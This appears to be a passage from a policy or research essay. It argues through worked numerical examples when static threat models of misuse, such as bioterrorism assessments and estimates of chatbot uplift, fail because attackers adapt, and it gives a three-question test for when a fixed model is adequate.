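In its 2008 review of the US bioterrorism model, a National Research Council committee objected that experts had to supply fixed probabilities for terrorists' decisions. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), all members of the committee, explain the objection in more detail in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. The model multiplied the probabilities of a long series of events, such as terrorists choosing a target, choosing a pathogen and obtaining it. Parnell and colleagues argue that this makes every scenario look negligible. Before September 2001, they write, the same method would have given a tiny probability to al-Qaeda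 attacking the World Trade Center with planes.

That example is less damaging than it seems. When there are thousands of scenarios, a low probability for one of them may be correct, and the analyst can still add up the probabilities. If there are 1,000 possible attacks and each has a 0.01% chance of happening this year, the chance of at least one is about 10%. The more serious problem arises when a government uses the model to choose between defences. If the government protects one target, terrorists become more likely to attack another, but the experts' probabilities stay the same.

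Parnell and colleagues describe three ways to calculate the terrorists' choices instead. The first represents both sides' actions as decisions and treats only events such as whether a pathogen works as matters of chance. The second has three stages, in which the government invests in defences, the attacker responds to the defences he can see, and the government then uses what it has to limit the damage. The third is a game between the two sides in which the consequences vary at random. The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

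Security games are models of this kind. The defender decides how to protect several targets or routes, and the attacker observes the defences and chooses his best option. The defender therefore has to choose the protection that leaves the attacker's best option as poor as possible.

Suppose an attack by route A succeeds with probability 0.5 and an attack by route B with probability 0.4. A success costs the defender 10, and past records show 70% of attackers using A and 30% using B. For the same money, the defender can either cut A's chance of success to 0.2 or cut both chances to 0.3. The expected loss per attack is:

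| Defence | Attackers keep using A and B as before | Attackers choose the best route |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Cut A to 0.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Cut both to 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In a model where attackers' behaviour is fixed, the best plan is to spend everything on protecting route A, because most attackers have used it. But if attackers switch to route B when A becomes harder, the expected loss is 4.0, and protecting both routes would have been better.

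Real attackers probably fall in between. In this example 30% of them were already using the worse route, perhaps because they did not know about A or lacked the skills for it. If a share q of attackers choose the best route and the rest keep their old habits, cutting A leaves an expected loss of 2.6 + 1.4q. This exceeds the 3.0 from protecting both routes if q is above 29%, so the defender only needs to judge whether q is likely to be above or below that figure. Protecting both is the safer choice for a defender who can't judge this, since its expected loss is at most 0.4 higher than that of cutting A and can be 1.0 lower.

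The effect also depends on what attackers can see. If everyone would normally choose A and nobody realises that it has become harder, cutting A reduces the expected loss to 2.0. A user who gets a refusal from a chatbot learns that a route has closed, but he won't notice silent monitoring, at least until he or someone he knows gets caught.

Being unpredictable can also help a defender. Suppose an inspector can watch only one route each day but stops every attack there. If she always watches A, attackers use B and the expected loss is 4.0. If she chooses at random, with a five-in-nine chance of watching A, either route gives the attacker a 22% chance of success and the expected loss falls to 2.2. An attacker who knows her odds still can't do better, because he doesn't know where she will be that day. The surprise roadblocks in Fortaleza may have worked partly for this reason.

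An AI developer often controls only one of the routes. If A is its own model and B is an open-weight model, the developer can make A harder but cannot achieve the result in the table's last row on its own. A government might be able to, for instance by restricting equipment that attackers need whichever model they use. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that assessments of AI hacking should allow for adversaries who keep improving their tools.

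### The argument against static models

The case against relying on a static threat model has four premises:

1. People respond to new capabilities and safeguards.
2. Their response is large.
3. Nobody knows its direction beforehand.
4. Cautious assumptions do not cover it.

If all four are true, a static estimate could be much too high or much too low, and a developer could not make it safe by adding a margin for error.

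People adapt their behaviour, and there is plenty of evidence of this among drug users, fraudsters, programmers and banks. The main objection to modelling this is that the attackers who matter most may be rare and determined. A group that has spent three years preparing an attack is unlikely to abandon it because a chatbot refused a question, and it did not need a chatbot to give it the idea. A model with a fixed number of attempts may describe such groups quite well. But their determination also makes them more likely than casual users to try another AI model or hire an expert when their first choice fails. The modeller can therefore hold the number of such groups fixed, but has to let their tools vary.

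**The response is not always large.** Changes in behaviour offset little or none of the benefit of seat belts, and evaluations of crime prevention found displacement in only about a quarter of observations. For the new OxyContin pill, however, the offset may have been 100% or more. Even if every attacker switches to a substitute, the offset is small when the substitutes are much worse than what the attackers lost.

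But the argument needs only a response large enough to change a decision. A safeguard is no longer worth its cost when:

Offset > 1 − cost ÷ benefit expected if nobody responds

Suppose a safeguard would prevent £10 million of harm a year if nobody changed their behaviour in response. If it costs £2 million a year, it is worthwhile unless people's responses offset more than 80% of that benefit. If it costs £9 million, an offset of just over 10% makes it a bad investment. A modest offset, such as 20%, would therefore change the decision in the second case but not in the first.

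**Nobody knows beforehand which way people's reactions will change the outcome.** *Coupled Contagion Dynamics of Fear and Disease* (Epstein, Parker and colleagues, 2008) simulated 1,800 people among whom both a disease and the fear of it could spread. When nobody reacted to fear, 99.9% caught the disease. When everyone who became afraid hid, 27.8% did. When 10% of people fled instead, carrying the disease to new places, the figure rose to 64%. Flight has spread disease in real epidemics too. Almost half the population of Memphis fled from yellow fever in 1878, and the cities with the most cases were on the railway lines leading out of it.

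Even when some people fled, though, fewer caught the disease than if nobody had reacted. The simulation is therefore better evidence of uncertainty about the size of a response than about its direction. Espinoza and colleagues also found that a mixture of cautious people and risk-takers can lead to more infections, but their comparison was with a population in which everyone behaved alike.

We can sometimes work out the direction by logic. Pant and colleagues proved that, for any given R0, a fixed model predicts too many infections if people reduce transmission as deaths rise, whatever the exact form of their response. A similar result holds for attackers. Suppose an attacker wants to do as much harm as possible and already knows his best option. A safeguard that makes some options worse, and none better, cannot increase the harm he expects to do. In the two-route example, either defence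 lowers his best chance of success from 0.5 to at most 0.4.

This rule is useful, but its conditions often fail. Drug users do not choose a drug for the harm it does, so they can move to one that is more likely to kill them. An attacker who has never compared his options may start comparing them when a model refuses him, and find a better one. A safeguard can also make its users careless, which gives every attacker a better chance. The effect of a policy can also change over time. *Epidemics With Behavior* presents a model in which policies that reduce transmission can backfire in the short run but not in the long run, whereas the harm from the new OxyContin pill seems to have grown over several years.

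**Cautious assumptions do not correct for leaving out changes in behaviour.** Suppose the modeller who estimated R0 at 2 uses 3 to be careful. She now has the right figure for how fast the disease could spread at the start, but her forecast of the total infected rises from 80% of the population to 94%, further from the true 69%. The higher figure is better for deciding how soon to act but worse for planning the later stages. Likewise, raising the number of attempts in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues can still leave its estimate of uplift too low, because its model raises the baseline as well.

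A worst-case bound can avoid this problem because it does not require predicting what people will do. Suppose at most 200 people a year could plausibly attempt some crime, the best route gives each a 0.1% chance of success, and each success does £5 million of damage. The expected damage is then at most £1 million a year, whichever routes people choose. A developer willing to accept £2 million of expected damage a year therefore does not need a model of behaviour.

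But the bound can be too low if the list of routes is incomplete. If the defender in the two-route example has overlooked a route C with a 0.35 chance of success, protecting A and B leaves an expected loss of up to 3.5 instead of 3.0. A very high bound is also of little use. If the worst case is £500 million a year, the true figure could be £400 million or £40,000, and a developer who acts only on the bound may withhold a model that would have done far more good than harm.

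The fourth premise therefore holds for only some cautious assumptions. Raising a single number may not be cautious. A bound that covers every plausible response is cautious, but the modeller may not find one low enough to be useful.

### Whether an adaptive model is any better

An adaptive model may be no better than a static one, even where the static one fails, because it depends on numbers that may be impossible to measure. Arthur and colleagues write that they know of no research measuring how much people gain or lose from each contact, so they chose values to show what could happen, not to describe a real disease. When they raised one measure of transmission from 0.020 to 0.021, a regular cycle of infections became chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start could lead to very different epidemics. A forecaster who couldn't measure transmission that precisely would not know whether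 to expect a regular cycle or chaos.

Fitting the model to data helps, but the results may not be stable. Hong, Das and colleagues estimated people's incentives in Texas from 90, 120 and 150 days of data, and each period implied a different pattern of future waves. In Colorado, all three periods implied the same pattern. Gozzi and colleagues found no sign that the data were too weak to determine their models' parameters, but the models' estimates of R0 still differed widely in some places.

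Parnell and colleagues write that parts of the US bioterrorism model needed medical data that did not exist for any of the pathogens, so the model gave an illusion of precision. A detailed model of how criminals choose between chatbots could easily have the same fault.

An adaptive model can still be useful without producing a forecast. In the two-route example, the model showed that the best choice depends on whether more than 29% of attackers would switch. Finding that threshold did not require measuring the share who would switch, and researchers now know to measure it. The model by Rahmandad and colleagues also suggests that a simple rule for behaviour can be enough, since including the response to deaths took only a few extra numbers.

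The argument therefore shows only that a static estimate is not enough by itself when a plausible change in behaviour could change the decision, not that every threat model should let behaviour respond.

### A test for when a fixed model is adequate

A modeller can use the following questions, starting with the easiest to answer:

1. Could people notice the change and gain by responding to it before the forecast ends? If not, a fixed model is adequate. An example is an estimate of the harm that existing users could do next week through a flaw that nobody outside the company knows about.
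2. Would the decision be the same under the worst plausible response, with the most attackers and the best route available to each? If so, a fixed model is adequate for that decision, even if its estimate of the harm is poor.
3. How large would a response have to be to change the decision? If it would have to be much larger than any seen in similar cases, a fixed model is adequate.

If a fixed model fails all three, the modeller should compare the options under several rules for how people respond. If one option does reasonably well under all of them, as protecting both routes did, she can choose it without knowing which rule is right. Otherwise the decision depends on evidence about how people respond, and it may be worth waiting until someone has collected that evidence.

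In the earlier example, 100 people a year attempt misuse and the protected assistant's uplift is 0.2 successes a year. Suppose the developer will release the assistant only if uplift is below 0.5. People will certainly notice a public release, so the first question does not settle the matter. If as many as 300 people might try, and the developer attributes all their successes to the assistant, the worst case is 1.2 successes a year, which is above the developer's limit.

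For the third question, each extra attempt adds 0.004 expected successes, so uplift reaches 0.5 when attempts rise by 75%. The developer can rely on the fixed model's answer to this question if attempts at similar crimes rose by 10% or 20% after earlier releases, but not if they doubled. The developer would also have to repeat the calculation for other responses, such as people persisting for longer or finding skilled partners, because several small changes together could push uplift over the limit.
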